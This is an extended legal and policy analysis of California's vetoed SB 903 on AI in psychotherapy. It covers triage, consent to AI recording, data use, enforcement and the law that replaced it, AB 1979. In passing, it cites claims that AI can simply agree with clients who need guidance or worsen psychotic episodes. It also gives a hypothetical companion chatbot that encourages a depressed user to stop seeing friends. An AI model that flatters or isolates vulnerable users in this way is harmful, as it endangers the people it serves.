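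The definition of triage and screening could have covered general chatbots, which legislators may not have expected. It includes any assessment of a person's symptoms to determine their need for psychotherapy, and it is not limited to clinics. Suppose the woman asks, "Do I need a therapist?" The chatbot asks about her sleep and appetite and tells her that she seems to be grieving normally and can wait. Under a literal reading of the definition, the chatbot has screened her without a professional's approval. The permitted uses would have allowed it to recommend seeing a professional if she had expressed serious concerns, but not to tell her that she didn't need one.

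A court might well have limited the rule to organizations that screen people for care, since the bill's title and most of its terms concern professionals. But the permitted use refers to an "individual" where other parts of the bill refer to a "patient or client", which somewhat supports the broader reading. A cautious company might have had its chatbot recommend a professional to everyone who asked, which would have been safe for the company but not very useful to people who only wanted to know whether two weeks of poor sleep was normal.

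### The objections about duplication and triage

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association objected mainly to section 4989.84, which contained both the advertising ban and the review requirement. They argued that the section duplicated the ban on unlicensed therapy, could have "unintended consequences" for the licensing laws, and would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care.

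The argument that SB 903 duplicates existing law is weaker against the review requirement than against a ban on AI therapists, because the licensing laws restrict what people without a license may do and SB 903 would also have restricted license holders. The Medical Board explained that existing law lets a physician use AI as a tool, and does not always require real-time contact with the patient, as long as the care meets the professional standard. A psychiatrist whose software chats with patients between visits might meet that standard today. Under SB 903 she would also have needed FDA clearance for the software, or some way of approving what it told patients.

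Opponents had a stronger case on triage. TechNet's Robert Boykin called the requirement a "clinician bottleneck" in front of intake tools. Staff of the Assembly's business committee, which passed the bill 17–0, similarly warned in June that the wording could stop AI from prioritizing patients in crisis. They advised Padilla to allow "valuable triage functions" that did not replace a human assessment.

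Research from England gives some support to the claim that intake tools help people reach care. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan, Carrington and colleagues, 2024) reports on about 129,000 patients of the National Health Service's talking-therapy programs. Referrals rose by 15 percent at services that adopted an AI self-referral chatbot, compared with 6 percent at similar services that did not. The study was observational, and several of its authors worked for the chatbot's maker. The chatbot helped mainly by making it easier to ask for help and by passing information to clinicians. Much of that would have been possible under SB 903, because a tool can collect information without deciding who is seen first.

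The bill's sponsors replied that it did not prohibit AI and only kept "a human in the loop". Benjamin Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers told CalMatters that providers had adopted AI fastest in intake and triage and were using it "without guardrails". Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist and member of the union, said in a May press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that AI was already "recommending the wrong type of treatment for our patients". She gave no figures, and the union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs. But a patient wrongly sent to a self-help course at triage may not see a professional for weeks.

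The late amendments addressed some of the opponents' objections. They made scheduling tools and the scoring of questionnaires clearly legal. They would also have let AI perform triage, which the June text had banned completely, if a professional approved the result. The last floor analysis still listed the same seven organizations as opponents, but the Legislature had verified that list on August 11, ten days before the final amendments, so it does not show whether the changes satisfied any of them.

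The final text still required a professional's approval before AI could speed up a patient's care. Padilla could have followed SB 1120 and required approval only when AI would delay or reduce care. AI could then have moved the man in Bakersfield to the front of the line at 11 p.m., and a therapist could have checked the decision in the morning.

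## Telling patients about AI and protecting therapy records

Since January 2025, California has required many health care providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health. SB 903 would have gone further for AI that records or transcribes therapy by requiring the patient to agree first. It would have done much less to limit what companies do with therapy data, because its data clause prohibited only what other laws already prohibit.

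### AI-written messages under AB 3030

Newsom signed AB 3030 in September 2024. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. The law, section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code, covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices, including group practices, that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). It does not cover administrative messages, such as those about scheduling and billing.

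Suppose a clinic's software emails a patient to say her depression score has fallen from 18 to 9. The email must begin with a prominent notice that generative AI produced it. It must also give clear instructions for reaching a human health care provider, an employee or another appropriate person. In an online chat or a video, the notice must stay on the screen throughout. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. The law sets no deadline for that person to respond.

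The clinic can leave out both the notice and the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The patient may then never learn that AI wrote it. This exemption is reasonable if the purpose is to warn patients about messages nobody has checked, but it means AB 3030 gives patients no general right to know when a clinic uses AI.

AB 3030 also leaves out much of private practice. Its definitions of a physician's office and a group practice both require physicians, so it does not cover a psychologist who works alone, or three family therapists who share an office, unless the practice counts as a clinic. SB 903's consent rule would have applied to any "individual, corporation, or entity".

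SB 903 might have made AB 3030's notice less common in therapy. It would have required a professional to review most AI-written messages about treatment, and messages that a professional read before approving would usually have been exempt from AB 3030's notice requirement. A clinic that used an FDA-cleared chatbot without review would still have had to display the notice. A clinic that let a graduate trainee approve messages might also have had to display it, because AB 3030 requires the reviewer to have a license or certificate and SB 903 did not.

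### Consent before AI records a session

Some AI tools produce text only for the therapist. An AI scribe transcribes a session and drafts the therapist's notes. AB 3030 does not require a notice for those notes, because they are not messages to the patient. According to a May 2026 analysis by the Medical Board of California, the Medical Practice Act does not require physicians to tell patients about AI either, although other privacy laws may apply when a physician records a patient.

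The most important of those laws is section 632 of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. A therapy session is confidential, so a therapist who secretly records one already breaks the law. But a client who agrees to "a recording for my notes" has probably consented under section 632, even if she doesn't know that AI will process what she says.

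SB 903 would have required anyone using AI to record or transcribe therapy, triage or screening to first tell the patient that AI would be used and for what specific purpose (proposed section 4989.83(b), in the enrolled text that GovBuddy reproduces). "To draft my notes of our sessions" would probably have been specific enough, but "to improve your care" probably would not. The patient, or a legally authorized representative, would then have had to consent.

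| | Penal Code section 632 | SB 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recording any confidential conversation | Using AI to record or transcribe therapy, triage or screening |
| Who must consent | Everyone in the conversation | The patient or a legal representative |
| Must the patient know that AI is involved? | Not expressly | Yes, and must know its specific purpose |
| Form of consent | None specified | A clear, explicit act, documented in the record |

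SB 903 was narrower than section 632 in one respect, because it required only the client's consent. If a client brought her sister to a session, section 632 would protect the sister too. The therapist would have had to follow both laws.

The bill defined consent as an express, informed and voluntary agreement, spoken or written, that the patient could withdraw. Three things did not count:

- accepting a general terms-of-use agreement that describes AI alongside information unrelated to medical privacy;
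- hovering over, muting, pausing or closing something on a screen;
- agreeing because of deception.

A telehealth company could not have treated a patient as consenting because she clicked "I agree" when opening her account or closed a pop-up about AI. The rule on general agreements had been stricter in April, when it excluded any agreement that mixed AI with "other unrelated information". By June it excluded only agreements that mixed AI with information unrelated to medical privacy. A clinic might therefore have put AI recording in its standard privacy form, alongside other privacy terms, and treated the patient's signature as consent.

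A patient who refused recording would not have given up "any of their rights to care". This would have protected a health plan member, whose plan would still have owed her treatment. It is less clear whether a therapist in private practice could have turned away a new client who refused, because the clause preserved existing rights and did not expressly create a right to see a particular therapist.

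The bill also did not require the therapist to tell the patient which company would hold the recording, how long the company would keep it, or whether it would be used to train AI. If the patient later withdrew her consent, the bill did not say whether anyone had to delete existing recordings.

The official summary at the top of the bill described the consent rule more broadly than the text did. According to the summary, a clinic would have needed consent to use AI "to triage or screen a person". The text required consent only to record or transcribe the triage. A bot that asked typed questions and saved the answers would have been a borderline case, since saving the answers is arguably recording them. A cautious clinic would have asked for consent before the first question.

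### How the rule fit the board's complaints

The three complaints that the Board of Behavioral Sciences gave as examples show how much depended on whether AI had recorded the session.

One therapist used AI to write session notes against the client's wishes. This would have violated SB 903 if the software had recorded or transcribed the session, but the bill would not have required consent if the therapist had typed a summary and asked AI to turn it into notes. Staff of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences concluded in August that the amended bill clearly required consent only for recording and transcribing. Ignoring the client's refusal might still have broken other professional rules.

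Two of the bill's sponsors told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that patients would have to consent whenever a professional used AI for administrative or supplementary support, which would have included writing notes from a typed summary. The bill's text was narrower. A Pennsylvania proposal, House Bill 1993, would require consent for supplementary support, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences.

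The therapist who accidentally pasted a client's details into an AI tool would not have broken the consent rule, because nobody used AI to record or transcribe anything. This was a confidentiality problem, and existing law restricts what a licensed therapist may disclose.

Under SB 903, the therapist who used AI for guidance during a session would have needed the client's consent if the AI was transcribing what the client said. If she only typed in a few of the client's remarks and read the AI's suggestions, the bill would not have required her to tell the client, though a licensed professional might have had to review the suggestions.

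### The board's request for written consent

In May, the Board of Behavioral Sciences asked Padilla to require written consent. It argued that a written form would prevent misunderstandings and give investigators an objective record. In August, its staff noted that the concern remained, and the enrolled text still allowed oral consent.

The bill required the therapist to document an oral agreement. But if a client later denied having agreed, the main evidence against her would have been the therapist's own note, which an AI scribe might have drafted.

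Oral consent has advantages too, especially in triage, where a caller in distress may not be able to sign a form before the call begins. A Florida proposal, House Bill 281, would have required written consent at least 24 hours before AI recorded a session, which would have ruled out recording most same-day appointments. Padilla could have required a signature for regular sessions and allowed oral consent for urgent calls.

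The bill let therapists choose whether to give patients the information orally or in writing, but some accounts overstated what had to be in writing. Padilla's own statement to the Assembly committee referred to "clear written disclosure", and according to the board's August summary, patients would receive the information both orally and in writing.

### What the data clause prohibited

Proposed section 4989.85 required any use of AI in psychotherapy records to comply with the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. It also barred companies from sharing, selling or storing data obtained from psychotherapy, or training their models on it, "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law".

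The April version had no such qualification. As the Senate privacy committee described it, companies could not share, sell, store or train on "any data obtained from psychotherapy". Read literally, this ban would have stopped an ordinary software company from storing a therapist's notes, so the bill needed some change. The amendment, in place by June, fixed that problem but also removed the new bans on selling the data and training AI on it, leaving a rule against breaking other laws.

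The first sentence also added little, because the confidentiality act already applies to licensed health professionals, including psychologists and family therapists. The act generally prohibits them from intentionally sharing, selling or using a patient's medical information for purposes not necessary to provide care, unless the patient authorizes it or another law allows it. SB 903 might have extended these duties to a few professionals on its list whom the act does not clearly cover, such as school psychologists, who hold a state credential instead of a health care license.

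The April version of the bill would have prohibited outright an AI scribe company from training its next model on recorded sessions. Under the final text, whether the company could do so depended on the confidentiality act. Training a commercial product does not seem necessary to treat the recorded patient, so the company would usually need her authorization. It could argue that better transcription is part of the care, but this argument is weak if it sells the improved model to other customers.

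The company could also try removing names and other identifying details, since the act protects only "individually identifiable" information. The April ban had no such limit. But it is difficult to make a therapy transcript anonymous. The act also covers information that reveals someone's identity when combined with public information, and an hour of talk about a person's divorce, employer and home town might easily do that.

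### Mental health apps and the 2022 law

The data clause would have mattered more if the confidentiality act had still excluded consumer apps. Before 2022, the act usually did not protect what people told a mental health app, because the app's company was not a health care provider. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Governor Newsom Signs Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan’s Bill that Ends Harvesting of Mental Health* (2022) gave the example of a question about how often a person feels "as if something terrible might happen". Privacy law protected the answer in a doctor's office, but an online service that asked the same question could sell it.

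Bauer-Kahan's AB 2089 closed most of that gap. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2022) defines a "mental health digital service" as an app or website that:

- collects information about a user's diagnosed or inferred mental health or substance use disorder;
- markets itself as facilitating mental health services;
- uses the information to facilitate those services.

AB 2089 requires a company to follow the same confidentiality standards as a health care provider if it offers such a service to help people manage their information or to diagnose, treat or manage a medical condition. The law's term "inferred" is important for chatbots because it covers conclusions the software draws from a conversation as well as diagnoses the user reports. An app sold as "AI therapy in your pocket" would therefore probably have had to protect its users' data even without SB 903.

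Because of the marketing test, SB 903's advertising ban could have left some users with less privacy. A company that stopped advertising therapy and promised only "calmer habits" might have argued that it no longer marketed mental health services and so no longer had to follow the confidentiality act. A company that kept the words "mental health support" in its advertising would have had more trouble making that argument.

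Newsom signed another extension of the act, Assemblymember Mia Bonta's AB 1979, on September 30, 2026, the day he vetoed SB 903. AB 1979 applies the act to companies that offer a "health care chatbot" for the same purposes. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), the definition covers generative AI that gives human-like responses, is marketed as "facilitating or supporting" health services, and uses information about the user's health or wellness to do so. The definition does not require a diagnosed or inferred disorder. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027.

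Bonta originally argued that the act already covered products like OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which was announced in January 2026 and lets users connect their medical records. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) disagreed, because information that users supply counts as medical information only if the company receiving it falls into one of the act's categories, such as health care providers. The committee had the bill amended to treat health care chatbot companies as providers.

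Whether AB 1979 applies still depends on how the app is marketed. If the companion app in the Fresno example is sold only as a friend to talk to, its records of the user's depression are probably ordinary consumer data under both AB 2089 and AB 1979. SB 903 would not have changed that. The company would have denied that its data came "from psychotherapy", and even if it lost that argument, the clause would have prohibited only what another law already prohibited.

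## Who could enforce the rules

SB 903 would have relied on the state's licensing boards for enforcement. Their strongest power is revoking licenses, which software companies do not have. The boards could have asked a court to stop a company, but the final bill set no fine of its own and gave patients no new right to sue.

| Measure | Who can act | What they can seek | How violations count |
|---|---|---|---|
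| SB 243 | A person harmed by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Each violation raises the minimum by $1,000 |
| AB 489 | The licensing board for the profession concerned | Injunctions, restraining orders and other remedies in existing law | Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation |
| SB 903 as introduced | The Department of Consumer Affairs | Civil penalties of up to $10,000 | Per violation |
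| SB 903, enrolled text | The appropriate licensing board or enforcement agency | Injunctions, restraining orders and other remedies in existing law | Not specified |

### Private lawsuits and board enforcement

Under SB 243, an injured user can sue without waiting for an official to act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this right as open to people who suffer "actual harm" from a violation. The $1,000 minimum helps most when a user has been harmed but can prove only a small loss. If a companion app failed three times to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, and she was injured as a result but could prove only $600 in losses, she could argue that the company owed her $3,000. In a lawsuit over a death, actual damages would usually be far above the minimum.

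A licensing board can act earlier because it does not need an injured plaintiff. If a chatbot calls itself a psychologist in 400 chats, its developer has violated AB 489 at least 400 times, even if every user felt better afterward. AB 489 does not set a fine for each violation, so the number of violations increases what a company owes only if another law sets one. A large number of violations could also help persuade a judge to grant an injunction.

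As introduced in January, SB 903 allowed fines of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances, according to Reed Smith's *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill*. BillTrack50 (2026) summarizes the same version as letting the Department of Consumer Affairs investigate violations and impose the penalties. The April 7 amendments moved enforcement from the department to the individual boards, and the enrolled text contains no dollar amount.

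SB 903 would not have created a new right to sue, but a subscriber might have used a violation of it as the basis for a suit under California's unfair competition law, which lets people recover money they lost to an unlawful business practice. She could have recovered her subscription fees this way, but not damages for a worsening depression.

### What a board can do to an unlicensed company

A board that finds a therapist at fault can suspend or revoke her license. Against a company that never had one, a board has four main options, most of which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences lists in its analysis of the bill:

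- If it has probable cause, it can issue a citation ordering the company to stop its unlicensed advertising and disconnect the advertised telephone number.
- Its executive officer can issue a citation for unlicensed practice, with an order to stop and a fine of up to $5,000.
- It can ask a court for an injunction or restraining order.
- It can refer the case to a prosecutor, because violating the licensing acts for family therapists, social workers, counselors and educational psychologists is a crime. Unlicensed practice can also be charged as an infraction, which carries a fine.

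These options can be combined, since the $5,000 fine is separate from any civil or criminal case. But the fine is for unlicensed practice, and SB 903's advertising ban was a different rule, so a board that could prove only that a company had advertised its chatbot as therapy might not have been able to impose the fine. The only remedy SB 903 named was an injunction or restraining order. The bill also let boards adopt regulations, and a board might have tried to use them to extend its citation system to the new rules.

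It is unclear how far SB 903 created criminal liability. The official summary in GovBuddy's copy of the enrolled text says the bill would expand "the scope of existing crimes" but does not identify them. The new chapter itself had no criminal penalty. The existing crime the summary most likely refers to is violating the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act's rules on releasing psychotherapy information, which is a misdemeanor if it causes a patient economic loss or personal injury. If so, a company that sold therapy transcripts would have been more likely to face prosecution than one that advertised an AI therapist.

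### An out-of-state app sold as therapy

Suppose a company in Texas sells a companion chatbot as "AI therapy for depression" for $15 a month. The company has no office or employees in California, and the chatbot always identifies itself as software. A subscriber in Sacramento complains that the chatbot encouraged her to stop seeing her friends and that her depression got worse.

Her complaint would be hard to pursue under current law. The company probably complies with AB 489, and bad advice about friendships doesn't break any of SB 243's rules. The Board of Behavioral Sciences could allege unlicensed practice, but it is unsettled whether that law applies to software.

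Under SB 903, the board could have saved a copy of the advertisement and written to the company. The company might then have ended the matter by changing its slogan to "calmer habits."

If the company refused, the board could have ordered it to stop advertising. The company sells through an app store, so it would have had no telephone number to disconnect. If the board could also prove unlicensed practice, the company could have been fined $5,000, about what it earns from 28 subscribers in a year.

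An injunction would have been more effective. A judge could have ordered the company to stop advertising therapy in California and held it in contempt if it ignored the order. Any argument that California courts had no authority over a Texas business would have been weak, because the company sold subscriptions to Californians. The injunction would not by itself have compensated the woman in Sacramento.

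Injunctions are expensive to obtain. The Medical Board of California expected SB 903 to bring only minor enforcement costs, which it could absorb, but warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it went to court. A board would therefore have had reason to save injunctions, its most useful remedy, for a few serious cases. A company willing to ignore warning letters might have avoided an injunction for some time.

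### Which board would have acted

The woman in Sacramento would also have needed to know where to complain. The Medical Board advises consumers to report an AI system that impersonates a health care provider to "the appropriate entity." That entity is easy to identify when a chatbot claims to be a psychiatrist, but the Texas chatbot claims no profession. Several professions treat depression by talking with patients, and different boards regulate them.

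SB 903 gave cases to the "appropriate" licensing board. In May, the Board of Behavioral Sciences told Padilla's office and the bill's sponsors that it could be unclear which board that was, because a chatbot might provide restricted services without identifying them as any particular kind of practice. The case could then belong to the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology, the Board of Registered Nursing or the Board of Behavioral Sciences itself. In its analysis of the July version, the board's staff reported that the bill still had not addressed the concern.

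Each board might have left a case against a software company to another board. In May, the Medical Board of California interpreted the enforcement section as giving each board authority over violations by its own licensees. That reading covers a psychiatrist who misuses AI, but not a software company, which no board licenses. The section's wording was broader, since it put every violation under some board or enforcement agency. Still, a board with limited staff might have preferred the narrower reading.

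The August 21 amendments left unclear cases to the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs or someone the director chose. The woman could have complained to the department, and the director could have assigned the Texas company to the Board of Behavioral Sciences, for example.

This solution was sensible but limited. The bill set no deadline or criteria for the director's decision and gave the chosen board no extra money or powers. The bill also left unclear whether the director could assign a case to an agency outside the department.

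AB 489 has less need for a rule to decide which board enforces it, because the prohibited word often identifies the board. For example, the Board of Psychology would handle a chatbot that calls itself a psychologist. But if a chatbot claims only to be "a licensed mental health professional," the phrase doesn't identify a single board, which is the same problem SB 903 had.

### What enforcement would have cost

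No fiscal analysis of SB 903 appears to have estimated the total cost of enforcement. In May, the Senate Committee on Appropriations called the cost to the health licensing boards "unknown, potentially significant." It expected costs to vary with the number of complaints at each board, and noted that some boards might have one-time costs for writing regulations. The money would have come from the boards' special funds, which depend largely on license fees, so therapists would have paid for much of the enforcement against technology companies.

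The Board of Behavioral Sciences gave the most specific estimate, expecting 150 extra complaints a year and asking for one permanent half-time analyst to handle them. Half-time work is roughly 1,000 hours a year, so the analyst would have had about seven hours for each complaint. That might be enough to establish whether a therapist had obtained consent for an AI scribe, but probably not to investigate how a company's chatbot works.

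The estimate was also uncertain, because the board based it on the growing use of AI and had seen few complaints so far. At the Board of Psychology's February meeting, a member asked whether anyone had complained about a psychologist's use of AI, but staff had no statistics (California Board of Psychology, 2026). The board still voted 6–0 to support the bill.

The 150 complaints covered only licensees. The Board of Behavioral Sciences also expected more work from complaints about employers and from cases that didn't clearly belong to any board, but it could not estimate how much. Complaints about companies like the one in Texas would have been among these uncounted cases. The director's new role would have settled who handled them but would not have reduced the work.

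### Therapists and their employers

Many therapists don't choose their software. A hospital or telehealth company buys it and tells them to use it, so SB 903 had to divide responsibility between the therapist and the organization.

The April and June versions of SB 903 divided responsibility according to who had chosen the AI tool. A therapist who chose her own was responsible for its compliance with the bill and for using it in a clinically appropriate way. If her employer required or authorized the tool, the employer was responsible for deploying it lawfully and directing her to use it lawfully, and she was responsible only for clinically appropriate use.

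The July amendments expanded therapists' duties by requiring every therapist who used AI to ensure that she and her supervisees complied with the bill. The Assembly privacy committee wanted people to answer for their own conduct and that of anyone they supervised. Employers kept their duties, but a therapist could now have been held responsible for using a tool that her employer required and that she could not make compliant.

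The August amendments protected therapists in that position. A board could not discipline a licensed professional under SB 903, or take any other enforcement action under it, if two conditions were met:

- the violation resulted solely from a feature of the tool that she did not control;
- her employer, or the company she contracted with, had "expressly or effectively" required her to use the tool.

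The word "effectively" would probably have covered a clinic that never ordered anyone to use AI but built it into the only system for video appointments. The amendments also said that her required use of the tool did not count as a cause of the violation. Without that sentence, a board could have argued that no violation resulted "solely" from the software, because someone always had to use it.

The table shows how the final rules might have applied to software that drafts treatment plans.

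| Situation | Therapist | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Required software sends plans to patients before anyone can review them | Protected, if she cannot change the setting | Responsible for unlawful deployment |
| The same software is optional | Probably not protected, because she could have declined to use it | Responsible, because it authorized the tool |
| Required software waits for her approval, and she approves plans without reading them | Not protected, because the failure is her own | Probably not responsible if it told her to review them |
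| She chooses the software for her own private practice | Responsible | No employer is involved |

The protection applied only to enforcement under SB 903. If a therapist knew that required software was sending patients dangerous advice and did nothing, her board might still have disciplined her under ordinary professional standards.

Employers would have been harder to discipline than therapists. The Board of Behavioral Sciences said it was unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers, and the final text had the director decide when the answer was not obvious. If the director had assigned a hospital's violation to that board, the board could have sought an injunction but could not have suspended the hospital's license, because it does not license hospitals.

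## The veto and the law that remains

Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30, 2026, and signed AB 1979 the same day. AB 1979 protects clinicians' independent judgment when they use AI. From January 1, 2027, it will do part of what SB 903's licensed review would have done in hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Its clinical rules don't apply to consumer apps that operate without a clinic, so the veto matters most for products sold directly to the public as therapy.

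### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening determinations, according to Nonalgorithmic. He invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

The enrolled text partly supports the complaint that the bill was too broad. The review requirement covered anyone who used AI in connection with psychotherapy, triage or screening, and "detect emotions or mental states" could describe a lot of ordinary software. But the bill also had more exceptions than its critics tended to mention. One covered AI used only for training or simulation, so a university could have let students practice on a simulated patient. The bill's statement of purpose, which GovBuddy reproduces, also referred to AI's "potential to expand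 clinical capacity", though that phrase would not have loosened any of the rules.

The complaint is weaker against the advertising ban, which covered only companies' claims about companion chatbots. Nonalgorithmic's account does not single out the ban or the rule on consent to recording. A California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must accept or reject the rest as a whole, so the veto blocked both rules along with the review requirement.

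The objection about screening describes the bill's text accurately. Suppose a woman scores 3 out of 27 on a clinic's depression questionnaire, which indicates minimal symptoms, and the clinic's software offers her a stress management class instead of a therapist. SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to approve that choice. A busy clinic makes many decisions like this, and approving them would leave less time for patients with worse scores. But some people understate their symptoms on a form, and a professional who looked at the woman's answers might notice something the total does not show.

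If a professional could have approved a standing rule in advance, such as offering the class to everyone who scores below 5, the requirement would have added little work for clinics. But if each patient needed a separate approval, Newsom's concern was well founded.

Newsom had also objected to "broad restrictions" when he vetoed AB 1064, the 2025 bill on children's use of companion chatbots (Newsday, 2025). He worried that those restrictions could unintentionally result in a total ban. SB 903 was less likely to have that effect in clinics, because it allowed most of the listed uses if a professional approved them.

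### What supporters and opponents had wanted

The reported objections resemble those of the bill's opponents, especially TechNet's warning about a "clinician bottleneck" at intake, but this doesn't show that the opponents persuaded Newsom. They had asked only for amendments, a position the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* recorded as early as April, whereas the veto ended the whole bill.

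Neither Padilla nor the sponsors seem to have responded prominently to the veto. When the bill passed, Joy Alafia of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists argued that AI can miss emotional cues, make psychotic episodes worse, or simply agree with a client who needs guidance. She wanted AI to "complement, not replace" licensed clinicians, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom endorsed a similar aim, but the two differed over how many specific duties the law should impose to achieve it.

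### What AB 1979 requires

Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote AB 1979, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill without the conditions it attached to SB 903. The Assembly was more divided over AB 1979, passing it 66–10 in the final vote, compared with 74–1 for SB 903.

The law's clinical rules, in section 22758.5 of the Business and Professions Code, apply to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes them as a response to the fear that providers could hand medical decisions over to software.

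When a "clinical decision support system" informs a patient's care, the organization must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider can still exercise independent professional judgment. The term covers AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

For example, software might recommend that a patient with panic attacks move from weekly to monthly sessions. If the clinic's scheduling system gave her therapist no way to refuse, the clinic would probably be breaking the law. The answer is less clear if the therapist could refuse but had to justify each refusal in writing, and her manager counted the refusals in her performance review, because AB 1979 does not define "reasonable steps".

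Another bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians who override AI recommendations. Newsom vetoed it on the same day as SB 903, objecting that its rules against retaliation would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, argues that California has therefore left open what happens when a clinician resists a system that her employer has bought and encouraged everyone to use. Existing employment law may protect her in some cases, but AB 1979 adds no protection against retaliation.

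**Work that requires a license.** The same organizations may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a license holder, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, a clinic could not have AI tell an unlicensed wellness coach through a headset, sentence by sentence, how to treat a patient's phobia. Trainees may use AI as part of a supervised program that leads to a license.

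These rules do not apply to documentation or communication that involves no professional judgment, such as reminders and automatic notices that a patient's record has changed. An AI scribe that only transcribes sessions would probably be exempt. AB 1979 does not require a patient's consent to the scribe, so the older law on recording confidential conversations remains the main protection.

### How much of the licensed review AB 1979 replaces

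The table compares AB 1979 with SB 903 for the five acts that would have needed a professional's approval. It assumes that a clinic is using the AI.

| What AI does | SB 903 | AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes therapeutic decisions | Approval required | Banned if AI acts independently and the decision requires a license |
| Conducts therapeutic conversations | Approval required, unless the tool had FDA approval or clearance and complied with HIPAA | Banned if AI independently provides treatment that requires a license |
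| Drafts diagnoses and treatment plans | Approval required | Allowed, if the clinician can exercise independent judgment |
| Detects emotions or mental states | Approval required | No specific rule; the judgment rule applies if the result informs care |
| Performs triage or screening | Approval required | Depends on whether the task requires a license and how independently AI performs it |

AB 1979 covers the most serious case, a clinic that hands treatment over to software. It also avoids much of the argument over whether the licensing laws apply to AI. A clinic cannot defend itself by saying that a chatbot is not a "person" practicing psychology, because the only test under AB 1979 is whether the law requires a licensed person to do the work.

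For most other uses, AB 1979 is looser. SB 903 would have required a professional to review and approve a draft treatment plan. AB 1979 requires only that the professional be able to exercise her own judgment, whether or not she uses it. A therapist who signed 30 AI-drafted plans in ten minutes would have had trouble showing that she had reviewed them, as SB 903 would have required. Under AB 1979, the clinic could point out that nothing stopped her from reading them, although she might still have violated her profession's ordinary standards.

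The word "independently" in AB 1979 is also open to dispute, as "independent" was in SB 903 until the Assembly removed it in July. A clinic could argue that its chatbot does not act independently if a therapist chose the exercises, reads a weekly summary and can switch the program off. A court might accept that argument for a program that repeats the therapist's own instructions but reject it for one that decides each night what treatment a depressed patient needs.

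AB 1979 could be stricter than the vetoed bill in one respect, because its ban has no exception for FDA-cleared chatbots. A clinic that wants to use one will have to argue that a clinician is sufficiently involved, or that the chatbot's task does not require a license.

AB 1979 also applies to fewer practices. It uses the definitions of a physician's office and a group practice from AB 3030, the law on AI-written patient messages, so its clinical rules leave out the same psychologists and family therapists in private practice, whom SB 903 would have covered.

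Enforcement is narrower too. The Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board can act against a physician who violates the clinical rules. A licensing board can seek an injunction under AB 1979 only if the violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license. If a clinic run by psychologists pressured its staff to follow AI recommendations, but licensed professionals still provided all the care, the injunction provision probably would not apply. The boards keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

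### An "AI therapist" app and a clinic's intake bot

The table shows which of the main California laws apply to two hypothetical products. The first is a subscription chatbot that a company with no clinicians sells to the public as an "AI therapist". It remembers its users and talks with them about depression. The second is a generative AI bot that a clinic in Bakersfield uses on its website to ask new patients about their symptoms, rank them by urgency and book appointments.

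| Law | In force | "AI therapist" app | Clinic's intake bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Now | Applies, including the suicide protocol | Probably does not apply, because the bot does not sustain a relationship |
| AB 489 | Now | May not use protected titles or imply that a licensed human is responding | Same rule |
| AB 3030 | Now | Does not apply | Requires an AI notice on messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read them |
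| Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Now | Applies, because the app markets mental health services and uses information about users' disorders | Applies to the clinic |
| SB 1119 | January 2027; most duties in July | Applies to protect children | Probably does not apply |
| AB 1979 | January 2027 | Only its confidentiality rules apply | Its clinical rules apply |
| SB 903 | Vetoed | Would have banned the "AI therapist" claim | Would have required approval of triage, and consent to AI recording |

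The company behind the app can keep its slogan for now, as long as it makes no false claims about results. A board could still accuse the company of unlicensed practice, but SB 903's advertising ban would have given the board a simpler case.

SB 903 might not have required a professional to review the app's conversations, because its rule on therapeutic conversation applied only in a "clinical or professional setting". A board would have had a better chance of applying the rules on diagnoses and therapeutic recommendations to the app, because they did not mention the setting.

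AB 1979 will treat the company as a health care provider for medical confidentiality, but expressly not under any other law. A board therefore cannot use AB 1979 to argue that the company is a health care provider and must employ licensed staff.

The veto changes less for the intake bot, because the clinic will have to follow AB 1979's clinical rules. The veto is probably an improvement for the man who tells the bot at 11 p.m. that he has thoughts of self-harm nearly every day. SB 903 would not have let the bot move him up the list until a professional approved. Under AB 1979, the bot can probably mark him as urgent at once, if a clinician can see the ranking and change it.

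The outcome could be worse for a patient whose needs the bot underestimates. Suppose the bot decides that a woman with severe depression needs only a self-help course, sends her a link and closes her request before any clinician sees it. SB 903 clearly prohibited this. AB 1979 prohibits it only if deciding what level of care she needs is a function that requires a license. There is a good argument that it is, since the decision rests on an assessment of her condition, but the clinic could call it a routine referral.

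The National Union of Healthcare Workers could face the same question if it used AB 1979 in its dispute with Kaiser Permanente over online screening for anxiety and depression. The union would also have to show that the screening tool includes AI.

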